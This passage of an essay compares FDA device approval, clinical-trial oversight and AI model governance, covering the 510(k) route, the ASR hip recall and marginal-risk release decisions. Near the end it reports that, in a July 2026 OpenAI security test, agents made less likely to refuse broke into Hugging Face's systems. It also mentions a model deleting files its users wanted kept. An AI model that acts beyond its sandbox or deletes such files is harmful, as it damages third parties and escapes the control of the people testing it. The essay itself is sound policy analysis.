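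Blood pressure readings can fall for reasons unrelated to the nerves. Patients who join a trial may start taking their tablets more regularly. A doctor who hopes for a good result may take a second reading when the first is disappointing. If a trial enrols people when their readings are unusually high, later readings will on average be lower even without treatment. Without a sham group, researchers attribute all of these reductions to the catheter.

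HTN-3 left open the possibility that denervation could work. Some researchers thought inexperienced operators had missed many of the nerves. Companies redesigned their catheters and ran new sham-controlled trials, which found a modest effect, and in 2023 the FDA approved two systems. HTN-3 had found no serious safety problem, so a regulator that looked only at safety would have had little reason to keep the original catheter off the market.

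### Generative AI as a medical device

The same legal standard applies to a Class III device that contains a general-purpose model, but nobody has yet shown how to meet it. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that, as of September 2026, the FDA had not authorised a device based on generative AI.

The boundary is not entirely clear. In *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies with such applications, describes an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics says the product uses a language model to conduct the conversation and a fixed protocol to do the medical work. Other companies want the model to do more. Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read both draft radiology reports for a doctor to review, and each received a breakthrough designation in 2026. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To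 Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that this designation is meant to ease development and review but is not an approval.

The FDA took the problem to an advisory committee in November 2024. Its discussion briefing, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), did not set policy. Much of it concerns how hard it is to keep a generative device within its intended use. For example, a program that summarises a consultation may include a diagnosis the doctor never made. An app that looks up known interactions between herbs and drugs normally carries so little risk that the FDA does not intervene. If the app contains a generative model, it may also tell a patient to switch to a different herb and drug, which is treatment advice its maker neither claimed to offer nor tested.

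The evidence is also hard to produce. A small change in the wording of a question can change the answer, and the FDA considers it unreasonable to test every conceivable input. It would want to know about the settings that control how much the answers vary, the instructions built into the device and any fine-tuning. It may also want information about the underlying model's training data, which the device maker may be unable to get from the model's developer. The agency doubts that its existing numerical tests would be enough on their own and suggests adding qualitative ones.

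No available method of evaluating a model is satisfactory alone. According to an FDA meeting summary, Dr Badano, an agency scientist, compared three methods in a talk. Standard test sets allow large-scale comparisons, but a model may do well only on data like those in the set. Experts can judge whether an answer is clinically useful, but their time is expensive and their judgements are subjective. Automated tools can also grade answers, but they need careful oversight, partly because information may leak from one model to another.

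### Testing competence instead of a list of uses

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which describes a possible "competency-based approach" modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. The agency states on the paper's web page that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what evidence companies will need. The agency also leaves open whether current law would allow the approach.

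Software testers usually run a program on a representative sample of inputs and check the outputs. The FDA thinks this may be impractical for generative devices because the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The retina program from the previous section always receives the same kind of photograph and gives one of two answers. But a chatbot that advises people with heart failure after they leave hospital would have to handle 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, of just twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient. Patients will also describe these facts in their own words, leave some out and remember others halfway through the conversation.

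The maker of the retina program can test it on a sample because a few thousand photographs look much like the millions that will follow. The chatbot's maker also faces a large number of future cases but has no comparable sample of them, and many of the questions have no single correct answer. Listing the permitted uses would not solve this, because a conversation can move off the list. A patient may ask about swollen ankles, which is a permitted topic, and three messages later the chatbot may be advising her to double a dose.

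Medical licensing faces the same problem. Examiners assess a doctor's knowledge and reasoning rather than testing her on every case she may meet. The FDA uses this comparison to explain its approach, according to Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past*. The agency also cites academic proposals to regulate medical AI through examinations, supervised practice and periodic re-evaluation.

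The tests would apply to the finished device, including its built-in instructions, data sources, safeguards and user interface. The law firm Wilson Sonsini concludes that good results for the underlying model alone are unlikely to be enough. The burden of proof would therefore stay with the device maker. The model's developer could give the FDA confidential information in a voluntary "master file", which device makers could cite with permission. Filing it would not mean that the FDA had approved the model, and the developer would have little incentive to disclose anything.

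The first part of the assessment would be benchmarking, which means standard tests away from patients. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups.

| Group | What the tests would examine |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within the device's role, admitting uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge, gathering information, calculating doses, communicating clearly |
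| Generalisability | Consistent answers to reworded questions, performance across dialects, literacy levels and patient groups |
| Autonomous action, where relevant | Planning safely, noticing errors in other software, stopping for human approval before irreversible steps |

For the heart-failure chatbot, a tester might play a patient whose breathlessness gets worse over ten messages and record when the chatbot tells him to call an ambulance. Telling him too late would count as a failure, and so would sending everyone with a cough to hospital. Another tester might spend an hour trying to talk the chatbot into prescribing sleeping pills. Refusing too many reasonable questions would also lower its score.

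The second part, clinical confirmation, would test the device in conditions closer to real care. The maker could run the chatbot on past patients' questions. It could also let the chatbot answer live questions while staff treat patients without seeing its answers, which the FDA calls "shadow deployment". Actors could play patients, or clinicians could judge the chatbot's answers in real cases. The most rigorous option is a prospective clinical study, sometimes with random assignment. The FDA does not think every device would need such a study, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

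The testing a device needs would depend on how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. In the FDA's examples, as Innolitics describes them, suggesting a cream for poison ivy ranks low and telling someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital ranks high, even though the device only gives information in both cases. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make the advice less directive. The risk may also be higher when the user is a patient, who is less able than a doctor to spot a bad answer.

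The FDA has not decided what a device should have to match. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* quotes two candidates from the paper: the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians and the performance of the median clinician. Wilson Sonsini adds a third, the care patients would get without the device, which may be none. Suppose the panel recognises 98 of 100 emergencies, the median doctor 90 and the chatbot 93. The chatbot fails against the panel but passes against the median doctor. For patients who would otherwise wait three weeks for an appointment, it may be a great improvement. If a doctor reviews every answer, the FDA may need to test the doctor and the device together, because the doctor may correct the device's mistakes or come to trust it too much.

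### Objections to the 2026 paper

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are largely new names for verification and validation, the usual checks that a device meets its specification and its users' needs. A more serious objection is that the FDA does not explain where the pass marks should come from. They normally follow from the design requirements. The catheter's engineers, for example, know what temperature the tip must reach. Such a requirement is much harder to write for a device whose answers vary by design, and Lenz thinks the FDA should arguably have dealt with this before discussing risk and tests.

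The paper also leaves open how much evidence is needed. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA does not state how much scrutiny each level of risk would bring, or how the levels relate to Classes I, II and III. The catheter company could calculate the size of its trial because it had one outcome, blood pressure, and knew what difference would matter. For generative devices, by contrast, the FDA asks commenters how a maker should choose outcomes and sample sizes. The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2023 proposal had much the same gap.

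The comparison with doctors also has limits. An examination can be short because examiners know roughly what kind of candidate is taking it. A person who can answer hard questions about heart failure can almost certainly tell which of two doses is larger. A language model's abilities are less even, so success on hard questions is weaker evidence that it can handle easy ones. Its training data may also have included a public test and the answers, which is one reason the FDA asks whether independent organisations could keep test sets secret. A newly qualified doctor spends years under supervision and treats one patient at a time, whereas a faulty device can make the same mistake in hundreds of hospitals on its first day.

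The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if the maker monitored the device closely afterwards. Innolitics considers this the most important idea in the paper. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, can bankrupt a small company and misses failures nobody could have predicted. Innolitics would benefit commercially if more such devices reached the market, but its point about versions is good. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she also welcomed the emphasis on monitoring. She thinks vendors should be responsible for keeping their products working well and says they do not always do so. Lenz recalls that the FDA has offered makers of other devices a similar trade in its guidance but has been reluctant to agree to it in practice.

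Monitoring can reveal that a device is getting worse, but without a comparison group it is poor evidence that the device ever worked. If the FDA had approved the original renal denervation catheter and relied on monitoring, it would have seen lower blood pressure in the treated patients and few complications, but it would have had no sham group to show that the catheter was probably not responsible for the improvement.

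A demanding standard also gives companies a reason to stay outside device law. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that many of them are focusing on administrative tools until the FDA clarifies what it wants, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". Public chatbots also stay outside device law as long as their makers claim no medical purpose. Owens considers them one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. Covington notes that the paper does not settle which functions would count as devices.

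In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports judging a device by its independence and the consequences of its errors, but wants the FDA to refine the scheme. It warns that a framework that is too strict or too lenient could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment.

The FDA had received more than 500 comments by November 2026, with widely varied advice, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists. Rick Abramson, who directs the agency's Digital Health Center of Excellence, has said the goal is formal policy guidance. Lawyers disagree about whether Congress would have to act first. According to the Mondaq article on the break from the past, new legislation is almost certainly necessary, while Lenz thinks the proposals for testing before sale fit existing processes and only those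 for monitoring may need new powers.

Covington thinks guidance could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and its main guidance only years later. In the meantime it made policy through decisions on individual products, and it may do the same for generative AI.

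## Clearance by comparison with an earlier product

Most device makers never have to meet the standard for Class III. *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, Shapiro's defence of the 510(k) route, reports that 98 per cent of the devices the FDA reviews before sale receive 510(k) clearance, and only about 2 per cent go through premarket approval or a variant of it. A 510(k) applicant still bears the burden of proof, but only has to show that its device is as safe and effective as the predicate, the earlier device it is compared with.

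Congress created this route in 1976, when hospitals were already using many devices that nobody had reviewed. A new company could hardly compete if it had to run trials while its rivals sold much the same product without any. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), Congress meant the comparison as a temporary measure while the FDA sorted existing devices into classes. *Premarket Notification Review Program*, an FDA memo from 1986, warned that judging equivalence too narrowly would delay useful devices, while judging it too broadly would let devices with new risks reach patients without adequate control.

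### From predicate to clearance

Suppose the retina program is already on sale and a second company wants to sell a similar one. The company first chooses a predicate. Under the FDA's rules, this can be a device that already has 510(k) clearance, came through De Novo classification, was sold before the 1976 law, or was moved down from Class III. Applicants usually pick a recently cleared device, and here the first retina program is the obvious choice.

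The FDA then works through a fixed series of questions, starting with whether both programs have the same intended use. They do, but if the new program also claimed to choose the treatment, the company would probably need another predicate or another route. Next the FDA compares the technology. If it differs, the FDA decides whether the difference raises "different questions of safety and effectiveness", a phrase from the statute quoted in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026). A new neural network raises the same questions as the predicate, about how many cases the program misses and how many healthy patients it refers. A program that also aimed a laser at the retina would raise a different question, about what happens if the laser is badly aimed, so it could not get 510(k) clearance with this predicate.

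Finally, the FDA decides which tests are needed to answer the remaining questions and examines the results. The company might run both programs on the same 2,000 photographs. If the predicate finds 87 of every 100 cases and the new program finds 88, the FDA can clear the new program. Reviewers do not have to decide whether missing 12 cases in 100 is acceptable, unless a special control sets a minimum.

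Since 1990 the law has let the FDA require data for 510(k) clearance, including clinical studies, when it needs them to judge a technological difference, though it may request only what is necessary. Kim therefore goes too far in describing 510(k) as having no testing requirement. FDA staff Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues (2026) write in *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that an applicant's performance data must support the stated use and show that the device is as safe and effective as its predicate.

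Refusals are nevertheless rare. The Institute of Medicine reports that about 15 per cent of the Class II and Class III applications the FDA decided between 2005 and 2007 involved new technological characteristics, and that the agency found 99.5 per cent of those devices substantially equivalent. The 99.5 per cent figure excludes applications that never reached a decision, so it may overstate the agency's leniency.

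The institute also points out that most chains of predicates begin with devices sold before 1976, and that the FDA never systematically assessed those devices individually. Expert panels considered the risks of each type of device and recommended a class for it, but did not check whether a particular company's product worked. A finding of equivalence may therefore mean only that a new device is no worse than one whose safety nobody has tested.

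### The ancestry of the ASR hip

The best-known failure of this method is the ASR XL, a hip implant made by DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company. In a total hip replacement, the surgeon fits a cup into the pelvis and a ball on a stem into the thigh bone. The usual design had a metal ball and a plastic cup, but the ASR XL used metal for both. Engineers hoped this would make the implant wear more slowly in young, active patients.

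DePuy obtained clearance for its ASR devices one version at a time. DePuy Orthopaedics' *510(k) Summary* (2005) compares the first ASR cup with one of the company's own metal-on-metal products, a Wright Medical system and a set of adapter sleeves, citing similar designs, materials and uses. The FDA cleared that cup in August 2005. It cleared the next version, the ASR 300, in January 2008 after 57 days, according to the FDA's database. In its application for the ASR XL, reproduced by Innolitics, DePuy named seven predicates, six of them its own, and described the change as simply adding cup sizes. It supplied no clinical data. The FDA cleared the device on 2 July 2008, 86 days after receiving the application.

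Metal-on-metal hips were in Class III, which normally requires premarket approval. But the 1976 law let the FDA accept 510(k) applications for older types of Class III device until it either moved the type to a lower class or issued a rule that required premarket approval. In 1990 Congress told the agency to set a timetable for finishing this work. At the end of 2012, 19 types of Class III device could still enter the market by comparison with an earlier product.

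*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the ASR XL's predicates, and their predicates in turn, back more than fifty years and found 95 devices, including 52 cup components. The claim of equivalence ultimately depended on three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Their makers had long since discontinued all three because patients needed repeat operations much more often than with other hips, according to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013).

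Ardaugh and his co-authors also objected to what they called a "split predicate". DePuy could point to earlier devices with a similar surface, a metal-on-metal joint or a large head, but by their account no earlier device had combined all three. Each comparison may have been reasonable by itself, but none could show how the parts would behave together. The metal sleeve that joined the large head to the stem turned out to be a significant source of metal debris.

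In the registry for England and Wales, about 13 per cent of ASR XL patients needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy withdrew the implant in Australia in 2009 and worldwide in 2010. By then about 93,000 people had received some type of ASR implant, according to *Living with a recalled implant*, a study of patients' experiences. Ardaugh and his co-authors think a clinical trial might have revealed the problem before the implant went on sale, since Australian data showed an excess of repeat operations after nine months.

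By contrast, the FDA required premarket approval for a related product, the ASR resurfacing implant. This implant had the same metal joint, but it capped the top of the thigh bone instead of replacing it, and the agency saw no suitable predicate for this technique. In August 2009, the agency told DePuy that the evidence was inadequate. American surgeons had been able to use the total-hip version for four years by then. The resurfacing implant never received approval in the United States.

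The FDA had little power to reject a flawed predicate, the earlier device used for comparison. Jeffrey Shuren, who then ran the agency's device centre, said in 2012 that the law required it to accept an eligible predicate unless the agency or a court had ordered that device off the market. A failing device may therefore remain available as a predicate if its manufacturer recalls it voluntarily, as UCSF (2013), Redberg's university, pointed out in its account of the research.

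### The verdict of 2011 and the defence of the route

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine whether 510(k) protected patients and promoted innovation. The institute's committee concluded that, with some exceptions, the process is not intended to evaluate safety and effectiveness. It added that the process could not become such an evaluation as long as the standard was equivalence to any previously cleared device. It recommended that Congress replace 510(k) once the FDA had enough information to design a successor, which Congress has not done.

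The committee objected that the data collected after sale were too poor to support a confident conclusion about whether cleared devices were dangerous. It saw no public-health crisis, and it thought that long use in clinics gave at least some confidence in devices that nobody had formally assessed.

Defenders of 510(k) point to the low number of cleared devices in the FDA's most serious category of recall. Critics cite the same recalls. In 2011 Diana Zuckerman and colleagues reported that most of the devices in them had come through 510(k) rather than premarket approval. That share alone does not show that 510(k) devices are riskier, because most devices come through 510(k). Suppose the FDA reviews 1,000 devices, 980 through 510(k) and 20 through premarket approval, and eight of the 510(k) devices and two of the others are later subject to serious recalls. The 510(k) devices account for 80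 per cent of the recalls, but fewer than 1 in 100 of them were recalled, compared with 1 in 10 of the others.

The lower recall rate does not justify the route either. Devices that need premarket approval are more dangerous to begin with, so one would expect more of them to fail. A recall also requires somebody to notice the fault and act on it. When DePuy withdrew the ASR XL in Australia, it gave "declining demand" as a reason.

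Speed and cost are a better defence. When the FDA cleared the ASR XL, an application for premarket approval could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a 510(k) application only thousands. A clinical trial of a new size of blood-pressure cuff would tell the FDA almost nothing, and its reviewers have more dangerous products to examine. The institute agreed that 510(k) is generally cheaper, faster and less burdensome for companies and the agency, but it also found that this encourages companies to prefer 510(k). A company that prefers it has a reason to present a new device as an old one. The committee reached no conclusion about innovation because the necessary information did not exist.

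### How small differences add up

A chain of predicates can be any length. Suppose each product may be 10 per cent riskier than its predicate and still count as equivalent. After eight steps the risk is 1.1⁸, or about 2.14 times the original, even though no reviewer accepted an increase of more than 10 per cent. The FDA officially requires a new device to be at least as safe as its predicate, but studies of ordinary size cannot detect a 10 per cent increase in risk.

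Hip implants show how large a study would have to be. If 3 per cent of patients with the predicate need another operation within five years, a 10 per cent increase in risk raises the figure to 3.3 per cent. With the same error limits as in the blood-pressure trial, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. For 3 and 3.3 per cent this comes to about 53,000 patients per group, which no manufacturer would enrol. After eight such steps the rate is 6.4 per cent, and a trial comparing the newest implant with the original would need only about 600 per group. The total increase is quite easy to find, then, but only for somebody who compares the newest device with the first one.

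This drift is not inevitable. Many changes are improvements, and if small errors go in both directions, they partly cancel out. But the company chooses the predicate and will naturally prefer one its device can match. Statisticians worry about the same problem, which they call "biocreep", in drug trials that aim to show only that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one.

In 2018 the FDA announced plans to publish a list of devices whose predicates were more than ten years old. Kim notes that critics replied that devices with newer predicates are not necessarily safer. An old predicate may be the better choice. An implant with twenty years of good results provides a fixed standard for comparison, whereas in a chain of recent devices the standard changes with each new product. DePuy's predicates for the ASR XL included a device that the FDA had cleared only months before.

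### The evidence behind AI-enabled devices

Kim, a researcher in law and computer science at Ohio State University, counts 1,247 AI-enabled devices, of which 1,195 (96 per cent) were cleared through 510(k) and only 16 were in Class III. Kim takes this as a clear sign that device law has failed to cope with AI. The 510(k) share alone does not show that, since by Shapiro's figure nearly all reviewed devices use the same route. Kim gives a lower share for all devices, roughly four-fifths, so whether AI is unusual depends on how one counts.

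The choice of predicates is more worrying. In 2020, the FDA cleared WRDensity, a program that uses AI to interpret breast density in scans. Kim traced its predicates back to 1991, and the older ones contain no AI. AI devices commonly have such predicates because the FDA groups devices mainly by purpose. Software that uses a neural network to mark the boundaries of organs can share a category with software that lets a radiologist adjust the brightness of an image. The five largest categories contain almost half of all AI-enabled devices, and none of those categories has special controls that deal with AI.

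A similar design is also weaker evidence for AI than for hardware. Two tubes of the same shape and material will carry fluid in much the same way, but two neural networks with the same structure may behave differently. Kim cites an experiment in which researchers retrained BERT, an early language model, several times. They changed only the random starting values of its final layer, but its accuracy varied by tens of percentage points. The variation is probably smaller for large models with plenty of training data. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that a newly trained model with the same design and data as an approved one perhaps should not count as new. The BERT result counts against this even so, and a regulator would need to compare how the two models behave.

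Such a comparison works only if it measures the right thing. Delfino and colleagues explain that many imaging products are marketed for a very general purpose, such as producing diagnostic images of the whole body. Their makers support this use with laboratory tests and overall ratings of image quality. They generally do not show how well doctors can perform any particular task with the images, because testing every possible task would be too burdensome.

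Delfino and colleagues describe a study in which three readers looked for cancer that had spread to the liver, using standard CT images and low-dose images that AI had reconstructed. The readers rated the quality of the AI images slightly higher, at 3.6 out of 5 against 3.4, and the AI images had a better signal-to-noise ratio. But the readers found only 136 of 161 tumours in the AI images, compared with 159 in the standard images. The lower dose may explain some or all of this difference, since the study changed the dose and the software together. A company that compared only image quality would have concluded that the AI images were at least as good.

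Clinical evidence for these devices seems thin. In a 2024 study that Kim cites, only 3 per cent of authorised AI devices came with a disclosed clinical trial, although some makers may have run undisclosed ones. Kim also cites a 2022 review of 86 AI systems for radiology, 70 of which performed worse on data from outside their development. Performance fell by 5 per cent or less in about half of the systems and by more than 20 per cent in a few. A new program that matches its predicate on one hospital's scans may not match it at another hospital.

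Kim would prefer to regulate medical AI as a drug or through a new centre within the FDA. A less drastic change would be to keep the comparison but require both products to perform the same clinical task on data neither company has seen. That would address differences in design and flattering measures of quality, but not the problem of a poor predicate.

### The marginal risk of a new AI model

Developers of general-purpose models also argue by comparison, usually in terms of "marginal risk", the added risk from a release given what people can already do with existing models, search engines and textbooks. Some compare a new model with their own previous one, and some with models that rivals have released.

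Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 required a comprehensive assessment of a new model only if it was notably more capable than the company's last model to undergo one. The threshold was a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated improvements. In August 2025 the company judged that Claude Opus 4.1 did not reach this threshold relative to Claude Opus 4, so the policy did not require a comprehensive assessment.

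This rule handled drift better than 510(k) does. Each new model was compared with the last fully assessed model, even if other models had been released since, so small steps accumulated until they triggered a new assessment. If three successive models each used 1.6 times the effective compute of the one before, the third would cross the fourfold threshold (1.6³ is about 4.1). Under 510(k), each could have cited its immediate predecessor.

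OpenAI used rivals' models as the reference when it published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers first fine-tuned the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, as a malicious user might. They then compared it with models that anyone could already download, and concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities available in open models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also allowed the company to adjust its own safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable ones. The company would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

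A good argument for such comparisons is that if people can already download a more dangerous model, blocking a weaker one deprives its users of the benefits and protects almost nobody. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that research on open models had often failed to compare them with what was already available. A model that can explain how to handle a pathogen adds little risk if a search engine finds the same explanation. But Kapoor and his colleagues also concluded that the research was too weak to establish how large this marginal risk was, so it could not show that the risk was small either.

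A comparison with a rival's model is stronger evidence of safety if the rival tested that model well than if it reached the market because nobody had the power to stop the release. It also matters whether the rival can still withdraw the model. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can add safeguards or switch it off, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. If a developer responds to a server-only model by publishing the weights of an equally dangerous one, a risk that could have been removed becomes permanent.

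Similar test scores do not guarantee similar risk. Suppose an attack requires ten steps in a row, and an amateur using the earlier model has an 80 per cent chance of completing each one. The whole attack then has a 0.8¹⁰ chance of success, or about 11 per cent. If a new model raises the chance for each step to 90 per cent, the improvement looks modest on a test of single steps, but the chance of a successful attack rises to about 35 per cent. An easy test can hide even the modest improvement, because both models score close to the maximum.

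A developer of AI models could use an equivalent of the split predicate. It could show that its model has no more knowledge of biology than one existing model, uses software tools no better than another, and is no easier to obtain than a third. All three claims could be true even if no earlier model combined that level of knowledge, skill with tools and availability. The developer would have to find a single existing model that matches the new one in all three respects, or test the combination directly.

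Drift is also harder to control when the comparison is with rivals. Suppose five developers release models in turn, each 10 per cent more dangerous than the most dangerous one already available. Each developer can truthfully call its own marginal risk small, but together they have raised the risk by 61 per cent (1.1⁵ is about 1.61). Anthropic's 2024 rule could not have prevented this, because it compared the company's models only with one another. A regulator could prevent it by choosing one fully assessed model as the reference for every developer and replacing it only with one assessed as thoroughly.

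The regulator would also need a rule for when a reference model later proves dangerous. Under 510(k), recalling a predicate does not cancel the clearance of the devices that relied on it. For AI models, the regulator could require developers to retest every model released based on a comparison with the dangerous one, and to restrict any that failed. It could enforce this for models that run on company servers, but not for weights that people have already downloaded. A developer that plans to publish weights should therefore have to provide more evidence than a comparison showing that its model adds little risk.

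## Rules for testing a product before it is approved

A developer that cannot rely on comparison with an earlier product must produce its own evidence. For a dangerous product, this often means exposing people to it before anyone knows whether it is safe. The company with the renal denervation catheter needs results from patients before it may sell the catheter to hospitals.

### Permission to experiment on patients

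In the US, the investigational device exemption lets a company supply an unapproved device for a study on people. The company may not promote the device as safe or effective, charge more than it needs to recover its costs, or unduly prolong the study. These limits keep companies from using research as a cover for selling unapproved devices commercially.

The permission a company needs depends on the risk of the study. A study poses significant risk if the device could seriously harm the participants, as many implants and life-sustaining devices could. For such a study, the company needs approval from the FDA and from an institutional review board, a committee that reviews the ethics of research on people. It sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the study, which may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. If the risk is not significant, the board's approval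 is enough, and the FDA may never learn of the study. The company judges the risk first, but the board can disagree, and the FDA can overrule both.

Whether a study poses significant risk can depend on how it uses the product. Suppose the maker of the retina program runs it on patients' photographs while a specialist still examines every patient. A missed case harms nobody, because the specialist will find it. But if the program alone decides who sees the specialist, a patient whose case it misses may lose her sight, and the study could well pose significant risk.

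A review board has at least five members, including one from outside the sciences and one with no other tie to the institution. They judge whether the risks are reasonable given the expected benefits to participants and medicine. They also check that researchers will tell participants that the device is experimental and that they can leave at any time, and will explain the risks and the other treatments available. A patient's consent does not justify a reckless design, so the board must approve the study before anyone asks a patient to join.

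The first study of a new device is small, often starting with fewer than ten patients. The FDA can also approve a larger study in stages, so that the company reports on the first few patients before it enrols more. A small study will miss uncommon dangers, but it limits how many people suffer from the common ones.

The plan for a study usually includes a stopping rule. The catheter company might agree to halt if two or more of the first ten patients develop a seriously narrowed artery. If the true risk is 30 per cent, the probability that this rule will halt the study is 1 − 0.7¹⁰ − 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹, or about 85 per cent. If the true risk is 5 per cent, the probability is about 9 per cent. The company has to choose the rule before it treats the first patient, because by the second injury it will have spent a lot of money, and its doctors may find reasons to think that the two injuries were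 a coincidence.

Companies must also respond to dangers that no stopping rule covers. If a company decides that an unexpected effect poses an unreasonable risk, it must stop the affected part of the study within five working days of that decision, and no later than 15 working days after first hearing about the effect.

### Gene technology from Asilomar to Jesse Gelsinger

In a device trial, the people at risk are mostly the participants, who have agreed to take part. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and some of their experiments might have endangered people who had not agreed to the risk. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread the DNA. Berg postponed the experiment,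 and in 1974 he and other scientists called for a voluntary halt to some work of this kind.

In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how research on recombinant DNA could resume. They agreed to match containment to the estimated risk of each experiment. Low-risk work needed little more than good laboratory practice, while riskier work needed sealed cabinets and controlled airflow. Researchers could add a biological barrier by using weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The participants wanted to postpone the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines with four levels of physical containment in 1976.

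The NIH relaxed the guidelines over the following years, partly because researchers tested the danger. In one set of experiments, scientists in a maximum-containment laboratory gave mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse virus, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. But the guidelines bound only institutions with NIH funding, so companies followed them voluntarily. The meeting had also set aside the question of biological weapons. The absence of disasters does not show that containment prevented any, because the experiments may never have been very dangerous.

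Scientists later extended gene technology from bacteria to patients. Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of an inherited liver disorder, which he controlled with diet and medicines. In September 1999 he joined a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania in which doctors used a modified cold virus to carry a working gene into the liver. Each group of volunteers received a higher dose than the one before, and he was in the last group. He died four days after the infusion.

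The trial formally had most of the protections that device law requires. The FDA and ethics committees had reviewed it, the doses began low, and Gelsinger had signed a consent form. But the FDA found that the researchers should have paused the trial and reported to the agency when earlier volunteers suffered liver reactions. It also found that Gelsinger's ammonia level just before treatment was above the trial's limit. The consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after high doses of a similar virus. The institute's director had founded a company with a financial interest in the technology.

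The FDA suspended the institute's gene-therapy trials. In 2000 the FDA and the NIH announced that sponsors of such trials would have to submit monitoring plans, and universities tightened their rules on financial conflicts. Researchers running similar trials elsewhere had failed to report most serious reactions to the NIH promptly. The Pennsylvania trial had a stopping rule, but the people who had to apply it also wanted the trial to continue.

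In device trials, gene laboratories and gene therapy, regulators are supposed to allow more exposure as the evidence grows. Ten patients are acceptable after good animal results, and several hundred after good results in the first ten. At each stage the regulator considers how much harm the product could do if it turns out worse than expected, and limits exposure to keep that harm tolerable. This requires somebody outside the project to know the results in time. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a drug regulator sees trial results on roughly the same schedule as the company, though in less detail.

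### What corresponds to a trial for AI

AI developers also tend to expose people to a new model in stages. They begin with tests in a sandbox, a computer environment meant to isolate the model from outside systems. Their own staff may then use the model at work. Before general release, developers may also give access to vetted users, as OpenAI does in its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity specialists.

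Each stage can reveal something that the previous one could not. Carpenter and Ezell note that tests in realistic settings can produce insights that are hard to get under controlled conditions. Staff may find that a model deletes files they wanted to keep, which a tester with a fixed list of tasks might never see. But employees know the model well, and vetted specialists have more skill and better intentions than some later users. A restricted release can therefore show that a model helps security teams without showing how much it would help a criminal.

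In a drug trial, exposure depends on the number of patients and the dose. For an AI model, it depends more on what the model can access and do, such as running programs, using the internet, spending money or working for days without supervision. A test with no outside users can still expose the public if the model has too many of these permissions or can obtain them.

Tests for dangerous capabilities also reverse the order of drug trials, which start with a low dose. To find out the worst a model can do, a developer removes its safeguards and tries to draw out its full capabilities. The first test may therefore be more dangerous than the finished product, and safety depends almost entirely on containment, as it did with Berg's bacteria.

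Carpenter and Ezell stress that even an unreleased model can be stolen or copied, so a regulator that waits for the point of sale may act too late. Patents would not solve this problem, since they deter people who copy for profit rather than people who want to do harm. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that a regulator might have to approve large training runs, data centres and some changes made after the main training.

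An AI law that required approval for sale but not for experiments could increase the danger. Companies test more when a regulator sets a higher standard than they would have set for themselves, which Carpenter and Ezell count among the main effects of approval regulation. For drugs, the extra tests are supervised. Under such an AI law, developers would have a reason to run dangerous tests more often, and nobody outside the company would supervise them.

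### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves with software tools, could find and exploit security flaws. During the test, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two models had taken part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, and that both had been made less likely to refuse requests. The research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had never intended to release it, so a regulator that reviews only products intended for sale would have had no reason to examine it.

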